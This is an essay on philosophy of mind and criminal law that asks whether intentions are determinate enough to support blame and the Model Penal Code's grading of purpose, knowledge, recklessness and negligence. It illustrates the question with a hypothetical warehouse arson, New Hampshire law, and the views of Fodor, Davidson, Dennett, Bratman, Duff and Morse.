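# Whether people and AI systems have intentions definite enough to ground blame

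## What blame and criminal grading assume about the mind

Moral blame and criminal law both treat the same harm as more or less serious depending on the state of mind behind it. People resent a deliberate shove more than a stumble, and courts punish a planned killing more heavily than a careless one. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime's definition requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Grading means assigning heavier or lighter offences and sentences to the same harm according to the offender's fault. Blame and grading both draw on commonsense psychology, also called folk psychology, which is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe, want and intend. Philosophers call these states intentional states because they are about something, and they call what a state is about its content. If a man intends to burn down a building, the content of his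 intention is that he burn it down.

Stephen Morse argues in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability* that the law must remain folk-psychological, because rules can guide only creatures that act for reasons. He writes that machines may cause harm but cannot do wrong. This distinction between people and machines depends partly on facts about minds. It would be harder to defend if human intentions were less definite than folk psychology implies, or if some AI systems had states of the same kind.

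### One fire, four states of mind

Suppose a man burns down his warehouse to collect the insurance, and a night watchman dies in the fire. The story has four versions, which differ only in the man's attitude to the death. He may have wanted the watchman dead. He may not have wanted the death but been practically certain that the fire would cause it. He may have known there was a real chance of it and gone ahead. Or it may never have occurred to him that a watchman could be inside, though it should have.

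These versions match the four levels of fault in section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for legislatures. A person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He causes it knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He causes it recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and doing so deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He causes it negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but is not, and his failure to perceive it deviates grossly from the care that a reasonable person would take.

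The scheme has spread widely. Herbert Wechsler, the Institute's director, listed thirty-four state codes enacted between 1962 and 1983 that the model had influenced in some part, including New Hampshire's. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the model's influence. The four definitions in *General Requirements of Culpability*, from New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court, follow the model closely, except that the definition of "knowingly" covers conduct and circumstances but not results. The state's judges filled that gap with the Institute's test of practical certainty, which the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied again in *State of New Hampshire v. Vernon Davis* (2024).

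The New Hampshire General Court's *Homicide* chapter, its *Arson* section, and the limits on prison terms in *Sentences and Limitations* determine the punishment the warehouse owner faces there.

| The owner's attitude to the death | Level of fault | Homicide offence | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted it, and planned the killing | Purpose | First-degree murder | Life without parole |
| Practically certain of it | Knowledge | First-degree murder, because of the arson; otherwise second-degree | Life without parole; otherwise up to life |
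| Knew of a real chance of it | Recklessness | Manslaughter; second-degree murder if he showed extreme indifference to human life | Up to 30 years; up to life |
| Never thought of it, but should have | Negligence | Negligent homicide | Up to 7 years |

In New Hampshire, a knowing killing is ordinarily second-degree murder, but it becomes first-degree murder if the killer commits it in the course of arson, which includes burning one's own property for the insurance. An owner who burns his building for the insurance, practically certain that the watchman inside will die, therefore faces the same sentence as an owner who planned the death. If he instead fumigates the building against rats, practically certain that the gas will kill the watchman, the offence is second-degree murder. The American Law Institute's model statute, *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, does not divide murder into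 degrees. It classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, reckless killing as manslaughter, and negligent killing as a separate and lesser felony.

In real trials, too, the defendant's state of mind can be the only thing in dispute. In *State v. Hall* (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 2002), the defendant had admitted killing his mother but argued that her death came from an emotional outburst and was not intentional. The jury had to choose among first-degree murder, two forms of second-degree murder, and manslaughter.

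Courts also assess fault separately for each element of an offence. The warehouse owner's purpose was to collect the insurance, and that does not count as a purpose to kill. Morse illustrates the rule with a 1957 English case in which a thief broke open a coin-operated gas meter and exposed a victim to the escaping gas. The court refused to treat his intent to steal as a guilty state of mind about the gas. He had to have intended the exposure, or at least been aware of the risk.

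### Five assumptions

Grading of this sort makes sense only if intentions have certain features. Michael Moore's *Intention as a Marker of Moral Culpability and Legal Punishability* (2011) argues that the criminal law presupposes a folk psychology of intention, and proposes a more complex conception informed by philosophy of mind, cognitive science and moral psychology. Moore separates suppositions about the nature of intention from suppositions about its content, which is useful because evidence against one kind may not undermine the other. Grading appears to need five assumptions. Four concern the nature of intentions: that they are real, distinct in kind, causally effective and known to their holder in a special way. The fifth is that their content is definite.

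The verdict relies on intentions being real. Under section 1.12 of the model statute, the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, including the state of mind. This assumes there is a fact about what the owner intended when he struck the match. Either he had the watchman's death as his object or he did not, however anyone later interpreted his behaviour, and a jury that convicts him of the wrong offence has made a mistake. Ordinary excuses rely on the same assumption, since "I didn't mean to" can be false.

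Having four levels with different penalties also requires that the states differ in kind. Purpose is aiming at something, knowledge is a kind of belief, and recklessness combines a belief about a risk with a choice to run it. Purpose is not just a stronger form of knowledge, because a person can act purposely without being practically certain of the result. An owner who sets a fire hoping, against the odds, that the watchman is inside aims at a death he thinks unlikely. Under section 2.02(5) of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, proof of purpose satisfies any requirement of knowledge, and proof of either satisfies a requirement of recklessness. The owner therefore counts as having killed knowingly, although he lacked the knowledge. The rule ranks four different states on a single scale, and philosophers and lawyers dispute whether they belong on one.

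Blame also assumes that intentions cause actions, or as Morse puts the commonsense view, "We act because we intend." Section 2.01 of the model statute makes liability depend on conduct that includes a voluntary act or an omission, and it excludes reflexes, convulsions and other bodily movements that are not a product of the actor's "effort or determination". An owner who has long wished the watchman dead, and who starts the fire by accidentally knocking over a lamp, has not murdered him, because the wish did not cause the act. The lower levels of culpability require less. The owner who was practically certain that the watchman would die burned the building for the money, and he is blamed for going ahead despite that belief. Evidence that intentions do not cause action would therefore damage the category of purpose more directly than the category of knowledge, though both would still need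 a voluntary act.

Questioning a suspect, or asking a friend "did you do that on purpose?", relies on people having some special knowledge of their own intentions. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning a way of knowing one's own mental states that others lack, or a special authority about them. The wording of the levels also suggests such knowledge, since it includes a conscious object, awareness and conscious disregard. But the law may need less self-knowledge than this wording suggests. To act knowingly, the owner must be aware that the watchman will die, but he need not have noticed his own state of mind. Purpose fits the assumption more closely, because it is hard to see how someone could have a conscious object without being able to tell what it is. Even so, courts do not treat the defendant as the final authority on his intentions. Under the model statute, he can fairly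 be asked to produce some evidence on matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the defendant", but these are excuses and justifications, and the prosecution must still prove the state of mind that defines the crime.

A court relies on the assumption about content when it matches the defendant's state of mind to the prohibited result. In a murder statute that result is the death of another person, so the owner's purpose has to be to bring about a death. Wanting the watchman "out of the way" might or might not meet that requirement. Matching is harder still when the purpose is conditional. The owner's resolve to bar the door only if the watchman woke would still count as a purpose under section 2.02(6), unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

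Beliefs must also have definite content and strength. For results, the threshold is practical certainty. For existing facts, such as whether the watchman was in the building, section 2.02(7) requires only awareness of a high probability, unless the person actually believes the contrary. To apply either threshold, a jury has to assume that the owner had a definite level of confidence.

### Fault without an intention

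Negligence assumes much less about the mind. New Hampshire law defines a negligent person as one who "fails to become aware" of the risk, so the prosecution proves that a mental state was absent. The owner who never thought of the watchman had no intention, belief or doubt about the death, but he can still go to prison for seven years. Blame therefore does not always require an intention to harm, and an argument that people lack definite intentions would not by itself rule out all blame.

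Even negligence involves some psychology. The negligent owner acted voluntarily, and the American Law Institute tells jurors to judge his failure in light of his purpose and "the circumstances known to him", so it matters whether he knew the warehouse employed a night watchman. New Hampshire's definition of negligence omits those quoted words, although its definition of recklessness keeps the reference to known circumstances.

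Other rules assign a high level of fault to people who lack the matching mental state. In New Hampshire, a defendant who creates a risk and is unaware of it solely because he chose to get drunk counts as reckless. Morse criticizes a similar rule in the model statute. He argues that a person who is getting drunk is seldom aware of a substantial risk that he will go on to commit a particular crime, and he calls it "often preposterous" to treat the drinking as equivalent to that awareness. He also objects to felony murder, the doctrine that the state of mind for one serious crime can support a murder conviction if someone dies during it. Under a full version of that doctrine, the owner who never thought of the watchman would be a murderer because he meant to commit arson. New Hampshire's arson provision does not go that far, because it requires that he knowingly cause the death. Minor offences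 may require no guilty state of mind, but the model statute, according to its explanatory note, allows such strict liability only where the penalty is no heavier than a fine.

Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to a wrongdoer's mind in everyday judgment also varies with the kind of judgment (wrongness, blame or punishment), the kind of wrong, their relation to the wrongdoer and their culture. On their account, people look for information about intentions when the expected gain in accuracy and future cooperation exceeds the mental effort and social risk of finding out, and otherwise may ignore it.

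Still, basing all criminal blame on negligence would not preserve the present system. Morse holds that society's dominant morality does not equate careless harm with the same harm done on purpose or with awareness, because the conscious wrongdoer shows a lack of concern for an identifiable victim. If the levels of culpability above negligence did not correspond to anything in the mind, the law could still blame the warehouse owner for what he failed to notice, but it would lose its justification for the difference between a sentence of seven years and one of life.

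### Fact, proof and ranking

People who doubt claims about intention often treat three separate questions as one: whether there is a fact about a person's state of mind, whether anyone else can find it out, and whether the state is fine-grained enough to rank one case above another.

A mental state is determinate if there is a fact about which state it is and what its content is, whether or not anyone can discover that fact. Suppose the warehouse owner also dies in the fire, without telling anyone what he wanted. No one will ever learn whether he wanted the watchman dead, but there may still be a fact about whether he did.

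Courts constantly have to decide whether a defendant's state of mind has been proved. In the *Davis* case, a man convicted of knowingly injuring a child he had beaten with a belt appealed on the ground that nothing showed he had seen any injury while he was striking her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court noted that he struck her many times over a prolonged period, leaving bruises and broken skin. It concluded that this evidence excluded every reasonable conclusion except that he was aware that injury was practically certain. The judges took for granted that he had such a state of mind and considered only what the evidence established about it. But the philosopher Antony Duff, in the chapter *Intention, Action and States of Mind*, points out that any account of how intention can be proved presupposes some view of what a state of mind is and how it relates to action.

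A mental state could be real and known to everyone in the courtroom, yet still be too coarse to rank. Suppose the owner survives and honestly reports that he thought the watchman "might well be in there" and put it out of his head. There may be no further fact about his mind that settles whether he was practically certain of a death or aware only of a substantial risk.

The boundary between manslaughter and reckless murder is vaguer still. In commentary reprinted by Open Textbooks, the Institute concedes that how extreme recklessness must be to count as murder cannot be "further clarified", and leaves the question to the jury. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Frank Dow* (1985), a defendant whom a jury had convicted of second-degree murder for recklessly causing a death by asphyxiation argued that the phrase "extreme indifference to the value of human life" was unconstitutionally vague. The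 New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld his conviction. This vagueness may lie in the words of the statute rather than in the defendant's mind. The two are easy to confuse because a more precise statute would help only if minds differed in ways it could distinguish.

The right response depends on which of these doubts is sound. If there is no fact about whether the owner wanted the death, then no fact could make a murder verdict correct, and better evidence will not help. If there is a fact but nobody can discover it, the existing burden of proof requires acquittal on the graver charge. If his mental state is real and discoverable but less definite than the current grades assume, legislators could keep grading crimes by mental state but use fewer grades.

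## Philosophical arguments: whether intentions are real and distinct states

Philosophers disagree about what would make it true that the warehouse owner wanted the watchman dead. Realists hold that his desire would be an inner state with content, which he would have whether or not anyone attributed it to him. Eliminativists hold that nobody has desires, beliefs or intentions. Interpretationists hold that he has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of his behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about what an intention is. Some think it is a distinct mental state, some that it is a combination of belief and desire, and some that it is a feature of action that involves no separate mental state.

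### Realism and the success of everyday explanation

Jerry Fodor, the best-known realist, based his case on how well we can predict people's behaviour from their intentions. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he imagined a stranger telephoning from Arizona to ask whether he would lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor answers that he will be on the three o'clock flight, and from this stated intention the stranger can predict where Fodor's body will be several days later, which nobody could do from physics. Such predictions nearly always come true. Fodor inferred that the theory behind them is probably close to the truth, and that people therefore have states much like the beliefs, desires and intentions we attribute to them.

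Fodor also explained how a brain could have such states. On his account, a person who believes something has a sentence-like representation in the brain, and thinking consists of computations over these representations, much as a computer manipulates symbols by their shape in ways that fit their meaning. A want and a belief can share a representation, which plays a different role in each. If Fodor is right, there is a fact about whether a representation of the watchman's death was guiding the owner's actions, even if the owner dies in the fire without saying anything.

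This is a good argument that intentional states in general are real, but it gives less support to the fine distinctions needed to grade crimes. The caller from Arizona can predict Fodor's arrival without knowing whether Fodor wants the fee or the company, and a theory could make such predictions successfully even if questions like that had no answers.

### The case that there are no beliefs or desires

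In *What is Folk Psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) break eliminativism into four claims: words such as "belief" and "desire" belong to a commonsense theory of the mind; that theory is seriously mistaken; a mature science of the mind and brain will not mention beliefs and desires; and beliefs and desires do not exist. If all four are true, they point out, Lincoln did not sign the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. The same reasoning implies that no one has ever killed on purpose.

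Paul Churchland argued for the second claim in his 1981 paper *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He wrote that commonsense psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and does not connect with neuroscience or the rest of natural science. He compared beliefs to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that commonsense psychology was never meant to explain sleep or mental illness, so failing to explain them does not count against it.

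In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich supported the third claim with an argument about the content of beliefs. He described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss, who answers correctly that President McKinley was assassinated but cannot say what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Stich argued that there is no firm answer to whether she believes McKinley was assassinated, because people attribute a belief by judging how similar someone's state is to one they might have themselves, and standards of similarity shift with the context. He concluded that a science should not use such loose categories. His example bears on grading more directly than Churchland's complaints do, because a court also has to decide whether a defendant's state of mind had a particular content.

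Confident self-reports cannot by themselves prove that beliefs exist. Eliminativists can give this reply to anyone who claims to know by introspection that he has beliefs, and Stich and Ravenscroft trace it to a story that Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956. Sellars imagined ancestors whose language describes only public objects. A genius named Jones proposes that intelligent behaviour comes from inner episodes resembling speech. His companions apply the theory to one another, and then learn, through approval and correction, to report their own "thoughts" without watching their own behaviour. They would talk about thoughts just as people do now, and would believe they had privileged access to them. But they would be using Jones's theory, and if it were bad enough, all their reports would be false.

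The argument is weakest at its last step. Stich and Ravenscroft find it unclear how the four claims are supposed to support one another, and note that explicit arguments from the third to the fourth are hard to find. People can hold a badly mistaken theory about something that exists, as some sailors did when they thought whales were fish.

Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, makes a different objection to people who deny that anyone acts for reasons. He argues that being convinced of this denial means responding to evidence or argument, which a mere mechanism cannot do. Churchland had already answered this kind of objection with a parody, in which a believer in vital spirit argues that anyone who denies its existence must lack it, must therefore be dead, and so cannot be making a meaningful claim. The parody is fair because Morse's objection relies on the commonsense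 account of being convinced, which eliminativists reject. Eliminativism is therefore coherent, but it remains a prediction about a science that does not yet exist.

### Two interpretations of one fire

W. V. Quine questioned whether the facts settle what people mean and believe. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and stages. Quine argued that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. Since people report beliefs in sentences, the content of a belief would be no more definite than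 the translation of the sentence that reports it. Quine did not want to abolish talk of the mind, however, and in a later passage quoted in Pardo and Patterson's *Morse, Mind, and Mental Causation* (2014), he accepts "irreducibly mental ways of grouping physical states and events".

Donald Davidson applied the problem to action. What a person does depends on both what he believes and what he wants, so an observer who sees only the act cannot determine either one. Suppose the warehouse owner stands to gain $200,000 from the fire, and the fire will certainly kill the watchman if he is inside. Two interpretations explain why the owner goes ahead.

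| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| How likely he thinks it that the watchman is inside | 99% | 11% |
| How much the death would count against the plan, in points worth a dollar each | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected cost of the death | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Level of fault | Knowledge | Recklessness |

On the first interpretation, he is almost sure that the watchman will die and hardly cares. On the second, he cares a good deal more but thinks the death is unlikely. Both interpretations predict that he burns the building, and that he would spend $5,000 but not $15,000 to wait for the watchman's night off. In New Hampshire, he would be guilty of murder on the first interpretation and normally of manslaughter on the second.

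Further choices might seem to decide between them. Suppose an accomplice offers the owner a ticket that pays $1,000 if the watchman is inside. The ticket is worth $990 to him on the first interpretation and only $110 on the second, so the price he is willing to pay should reveal how sure he is. But this test assumes that a dollar is worth as much to him whether or not the watchman is inside. Without that assumption, the second interpretation can match the first again. Let p be the probability he gives to the watchman's being inside, and let u(in) and u(out) be the value to him of what happens in each case. The value of any option is then

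p × u(in) + (1 − p) × u(out).

Every option's total stays the same if we replace p with a different probability q, multiply every u(in) by p/q, and multiply every u(out) by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p at 0.99 and q at 0.11, outcomes with the watchman inside count nine times as much, so the death subtracts 90,000 points in the second column and 10,000 in the first. Outcomes with the building empty count one eighty-ninth as much. If the owner values money in this way, the ticket is again worth $990 to him, and no other bet on the watchman's whereabouts will distinguish the two interpretations.

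Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Robert Aumann raised it in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, with the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to the man without her, so he prefers bets that pay if she lives, and the bets he accepts therefore do not reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive.

Aumann's husband has an understandable reason to value money differently in the two cases, and the warehouse owner does not. Other behaviour would also count against the second interpretation. If the watchman's car stood in the yard and the duty roster lay on the owner's desk, a sensible man would have been nearly sure the watchman was inside. If the owner showed no surprise when firefighters found the body, that would also suggest he expected it. An interpreter could save the second interpretation by adding that he misread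 the roster and hid his shock. But under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should prefer the reading that makes a person more rational and more often right, and each addition makes the owner less so. With more behaviour to go on, an interpreter could therefore usually choose between confidence of 99 per cent and of 11 per cent, but perhaps never between 95 and 90, and practical certainty has to begin somewhere in that region.

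Davidson thought any leftover indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same facts in different numbers. The comparison is less reassuring for a criminal code, because "practically certain" marks a point on the scale of belief alone, and a legal limit of thirty degrees would have no definite meaning if the regulation didn't name the scale.

A realist would answer that when behaviour fits two accounts of the owner's mental state equally well, only the evidence is tied, and the owner's brain determines which account is true. But Duff argues in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that to identify a mental state with a brain state, scientists must first have some other way of knowing who is in that mental state. They could calibrate their instruments on people whose beliefs nobody doubts and then examine the owner. But any imprecision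 in the original attributions would carry over to the results, so a scan might distinguish near-certainty from doubt without showing where practical certainty starts.

Daniel Dennett accepted more indeterminacy than Davidson did. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. His examples were rows of black bars obscured by random dots. An observer who describes one as "bars, with some noise" gets individual dots wrong but still identifies a real pattern. Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. Two observers might find different patterns in the same person, each dismissing as noise what the other treats as significant, and both might predict well. Unlike Davidson's rival interpretations, which agree about everything observable, these can predict different acts. Dennett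 held that even when the predictions differ, there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really has.

### Half-beliefs and improvised motives

Indeterminacy can also arise without rival interpretations. Eric Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) describes someone gradually forgetting the name of an old college roommate. On some days he can produce the name, on others he would only recognize it, and the belief does not disappear on any particular day. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, speak, feel and infer. On this view, when a person has only some of these dispositions, an accurate description lists which ones he has, and there is no further fact about whether he has the belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's later examples, a professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to her students suggest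 that she assumes otherwise.

The warehouse owner could be in a similar state. Suppose he tells his accomplice that the building is empty and feels sincere, yet changes the subject whenever the watchman comes up and avoids looking at the lit window. Whether he is aware of the risk may have no straightforward answer, but a court deciding whether he consciously disregarded it must give one. Schwitzgebel's account is persuasive for long-held attitudes that people rarely examine, but much less so when someone has just considered a question and answered it, as the owner would have if he had looked up at the window and thought, "he's in there".

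Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Readers can argue about whether she wanted to punish her lover or to escape, but because she is fictional, there is no fact beyond the text. Chater argues that if she had been real and had survived, her own account of her motives would have been just another interpretation. He believes the brain invents thoughts, beliefs and motives as it needs them, using its earlier inventions as precedents. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people confidently explain choices they did not make. These experiments are better evidence of how people explain their actions than of what motivated those actions.

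Even if Chater is right, improvised thoughts can still guide action. An owner who thinks, as he strikes the match, that the watchman's death would suit him has had that thought, even if his brain has only just composed it, and it may lead him to bar the door. Chater's theory casts more doubt on the idea that the owner had secretly wanted the watchman dead for years. Criminal law relies less on that idea because it deals mainly with his state of mind when he acted.

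### Whether intending is more than believing and wanting

Even a realist about beliefs and desires may doubt that intentions are a further kind of mental state. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that they are. Suppose that on Monday the owner is torn between burning the warehouse and selling it. On Tuesday he decides to burn it on Friday night. He stops considering the sale unless something new comes up, turns down an invitation for Friday, and begins to think about where to buy petrol. He might have wanted to burn the building just as much on Monday, when he did none of this. According to Bratman, an intention settles deliberation, rules out later plans that conflict with it, and prompts reasoning about means. It is also subject to stricter standards than a desire, since a person can rationally want both to burn the warehouse and to sell it intact,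 but can't rationally intend to do both.

Bratman also considered choices between equally attractive options. A driver who likes two bookshops equally and could stop at either on the way home still has to settle on one. Once he does, he plans his route around it, even though he still wants to visit both equally.

These functions help to distinguish purpose from knowledge. An owner whose plan includes the watchman's death must work out how to keep him inside, and will reject any version of the plan that lets him escape. If the owner is merely certain that the watchman will die, he has no need to keep him there, and his plan would go forward unchanged if the watchman left early. The two owners may be equally confident of the death, and may even dislike the watchman equally, but they will reason and act differently.

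Neil Sinhababu replies in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) that intending to do something consists of a desire and a suitably related belief about means. The owner's desire for the insurance money, combined with his belief that petrol would help, already gives him a motive to buy petrol. Sinhababu argues that his account can also explain why forming an intention tends to end deliberation. A defender could say that once the owner has found a way to get what he most wants, he has little reason to keep comparing alternatives. The bookshop case is harder to answer because the driver's desires do not favour either shop, so a defender has to explain the driver's choice by a difference in his beliefs or a slight change in his desires.

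Criminal law could still separate purpose from knowledge whether or not intentions are distinct states. If Sinhababu is right, purpose is a desire for the death joined to a belief about how to bring it about, while knowledge is a belief without that desire. The line between them would be less sharp, though, because desires come in degrees and decisions usually do not. An owner who would be mildly pleased by the death might or might not count as wanting it enough. The legal definitions do not settle this because, as Morse notes, they include no degree of commitment or rationality, so someone who acts ambivalently and for foolish reasons can still act on purpose.

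### Intention as a feature of action

Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the assumption, common to Bratman and Sinhababu, that an intention is a state behind the action. In *Intention* (1957) she described a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. These are four descriptions of one action. Anscombe held that his intention lies in this order of means and ends, and that there is no need to look for a separate mental event that accompanies the pumping.

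Duff brings a similar view to criminal law. He rejects the picture, common among judges and legal writers, of intention as a private state that jurors must infer from outward behaviour. He calls this picture dualism, but points out that a materialist who identifies the mind with the brain can hold the same view of how we know other minds. He argues that the inferences this picture requires would have too little support. A doctor can infer measles from a rash because doctors have repeatedly found the virus along with the rash. But nobody has observed other people's hidden intentions along with their behaviour, so each person would have to generalize from their own case alone.

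Duff also denies that witnesses start from bare bodily movements. He doubts that he could infer anything about a man's intentions from a description of only how the man's limbs moved, whereas it is easy to infer them from the fact that the man bought a rail ticket to London. He also holds that no thought is an intention in itself. The words "I'll do it" may express a decision or an idle fancy, depending on how they relate to actually doing it. Duff adds that no one can coherently imagine a world in which people never did what they intended, though such a world would be possible if intention and action were entirely separate.

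Duff discusses the English case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set light to it. An observer could see that she lit the petrol intentionally. Duff would look for her further aim in her relations with Mrs Booth, her precautions against detection and her failure to call the fire brigade. He would also ask what she would have counted as success, and what she would have done if she had found that Mrs Booth had moved away. The answers show that the act was part of a larger pattern of action, aimed at frightening Mrs Booth into leaving town. Duff compares this to working out the meaning of a book, sometimes from only a few of its pages.

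These arguments count more against the view that the mind is private and closed to outside observation than against Fodor's realism. Scientists accepted molecules because molecules explained how gases behave, without first observing the two together. Stich and Ravenscroft note that Jones, in Sellars's story, posits thoughts in the same way. An intention can also be a distinct inner state even if the concept of intention is tied to that of action. Similarly, nothing would count as a poison if it could never harm anyone, but arsenic is still a substance with its own structure.

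On Duff's alternative, judgments about intention can still be true or false. Someone who takes a boxer's mistimed demonstration of a left hook for an assault is mistaken, and can discover this by learning more about the context. Because the pattern includes what a person would have done, there can even be a fact about whether an owner who died in the fire would have counted the night as a failure had the watchman walked out unharmed. But some books support two readings however carefully one studies them, and Duff gives no argument that human conduct always supports just one.

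Duff's view is hardest to defend in the case of someone who has resolved to burn a warehouse on Friday but has done nothing about it yet. Duff says that such a person has committed himself to the act, much as a promise would commit him, which brings Duff close to Bratman. He calls his account a bare sketch and says what he writes elsewhere about the meaning of intention in law does not depend on it. Gardner, in *Criminal Law and the Uses of Theory*, recalls that when he and Heike Jung reviewed Duff's book, they thought Duff too optimistic about finding a comprehensive theory of mens rea. Donnelly-Lazarov (2017), in *Intention in Criminal Law*, agrees with Duff that intentions are not inner states, and also denies that intention is linked exclusively to the reasons for which people act. She thinks courts have difficulty saying whether a defendant intended a result because the law is mistaken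 on these points.

### How much of this the law needs

Morse argues that the law should stay out of most of these disputes because criminal responsibility requires only the capacity to act for reasons, which people need for rules to guide them. A person who has that capacity and fails to use it is still responsible. None of this requires sentences in the brain or plans of Bratman's kind. *Inevitable Mens Rea* also distinguishes theories that identify mental states with brain states from theories that say our beliefs about mental states are radically false. On the first kind of theory, the owner's desire for the money is a state of his brain, but he still has the desire.

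Morse concedes that if reasons play no causal role in what people do, then responsibility rests on a factual mistake. He thinks the evidence that reasons play no such role is weak, and he would place a heavy burden of persuasion on anyone who claims it. He also quotes Fodor's warning that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". The scale of the loss is a good reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it does not make commonsense psychology more likely to be true.

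Pardo and Patterson question whether responsibility needs even this causal claim. They find Morse's view close to Davidson's. Davidson argued that reasons must be causes because a person can have several reasons for an act and act on only one. The owner might want both the insurance money and revenge on the watchman, but light the fire only for the money. Davidson thought that only causation could make the money his real reason. Pardo and Patterson suggest that purpose could do so instead. When a baseball player bunts, tapping the ball softly so that a team-mate can reach second base, it is true or false that he did it for that purpose, and we can say which without describing how events in his brain moved his arms.

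Pardo and Patterson also raise a problem for the causal account. Suppose that the owner's desire for the watchman's death unnerves him so much that his hand shakes and he drops a lamp. His desire has caused the fire, but he did not start it in order to kill anyone. Pardo and Patterson argue only that responsibility could rest on either account, and do not try to show which is correct. On their view, an explanation in terms of purpose may be true because of the reasoning that the person expressed or would endorse afterwards. They allow that uncertainty about a person's reasons may sometimes be metaphysical. If it were in the owner's case, there would be no fact about whether he acted for money or for revenge.

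Morse's defence of mens rea is narrower than its title suggests, because he says he is arguing for including mental states in the definitions of crimes generally, not for any particular way of classifying or ranking them. If his argument succeeds, it explains why an arsonist deserves blame and a man who trips over a lamp does not, but it leaves unexplained why a knowing killer deserves a longer sentence than a reckless one.

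### When two interpretations tie

If one interpretation of a defendant is clearly the best, interpretationism meets most of the requirements for blame. It also relies on a presumption of rationality that the law shares. As Duff observes, when we say that someone acted intentionally, we normally presume that he can grasp and weigh reasons, and duress and insanity excuse people by defeating that presumption. Davidson's principle of charity begins from the same presumption.

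A tie is harder to deal with. If the two interpretations of the fire were equally good, given everything the owner did and would have done, then on an interpretationist view there would be no fact about whether he was practically certain that the watchman would die. On both interpretations, though, he started the fire on purpose, for money, aware that the watchman might be inside. Some philosophers of language treat a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. A court that treated tied interpretations the same way would convict the owner of arson and of recklessly causing the death, but acquit him of causing it knowingly. Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one, so when interpretations place a defendant at different levels, he meets the lowest of those levels on all of them.

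A jury with a reasonable doubt about the owner's confidence would reach the same verdict, but a new witness might resolve that doubt, which no witness could do for a true tie.

The method gives a less satisfying result when the interpretations do not all make the person guilty of the same crime. Suppose a doctor injects a dying patient with a large dose of morphine. On one interpretation, she means to relieve pain and believes the dose is safe. On the other, she means to end the patient's life. If the two interpretations were equally good, the court would have to acquit her, even though she is a murderer on one of them. Dennett's view adds a complication, because two patterns can describe the doctor's life equally well overall but differ on particular acts. The injection might fit one pattern and count as noise in the other, and their equal overall fit would not show which pattern to apply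 to it.

Personal blame could work much like the verdict on the owner. If the interpretations of the fire truly tied, nobody, not even the owner, could tell the watchman's widow whether he had been sure that her husband would die. She would still have reason to resent the owner, because on both interpretations he knew that her husband might be inside and lit the fire anyway.

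## Philosophical arguments: what exactly an agent intends

Even if everyone agrees about what the warehouse owner believed, wanted and planned, a court still has to decide whether his plan matches the result that the statute prohibits. Few killers think in a statute's words. If a man told himself only "I'll get Pat", jurors must decide whether he intended to cause a death.

Duff points out that whether someone acts intentionally depends on how the act is described. Someone who does not know that his wine contains poison drinks the wine intentionally but the poison unintentionally, although he takes only one drink. In the English rape case of *Morgan*, the trial judge told jurors that, to be guilty, each defendant must have intended to have intercourse with the woman without her consent. It was not enough that he intended intercourse and that she did not in fact consent.

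The content of an intention matters even more when the intended harm never happens. Under the English statutes that Duff describes, a stone counts as an offensive weapon only if the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it. A trespasser can be guilty of burglary as soon as he enters a building intending to steal. Only the intention separates these crimes from innocently carrying a stone or simply trespassing, so if it has no definite content, the prosecution cannot establish either crime.

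### How a narrow description removes the harm

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) examines the doctrine, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee even though it would be wrong to aim at it as an end or as a means. She retells a story about explorers leaving a cave. The fat man leading them gets stuck in its mouth, floodwater is rising behind him, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them saying that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought the excuse ridiculous. If it works, the doctrine rules out very little, and any criminal offence that requires a purpose to kill covers very little.

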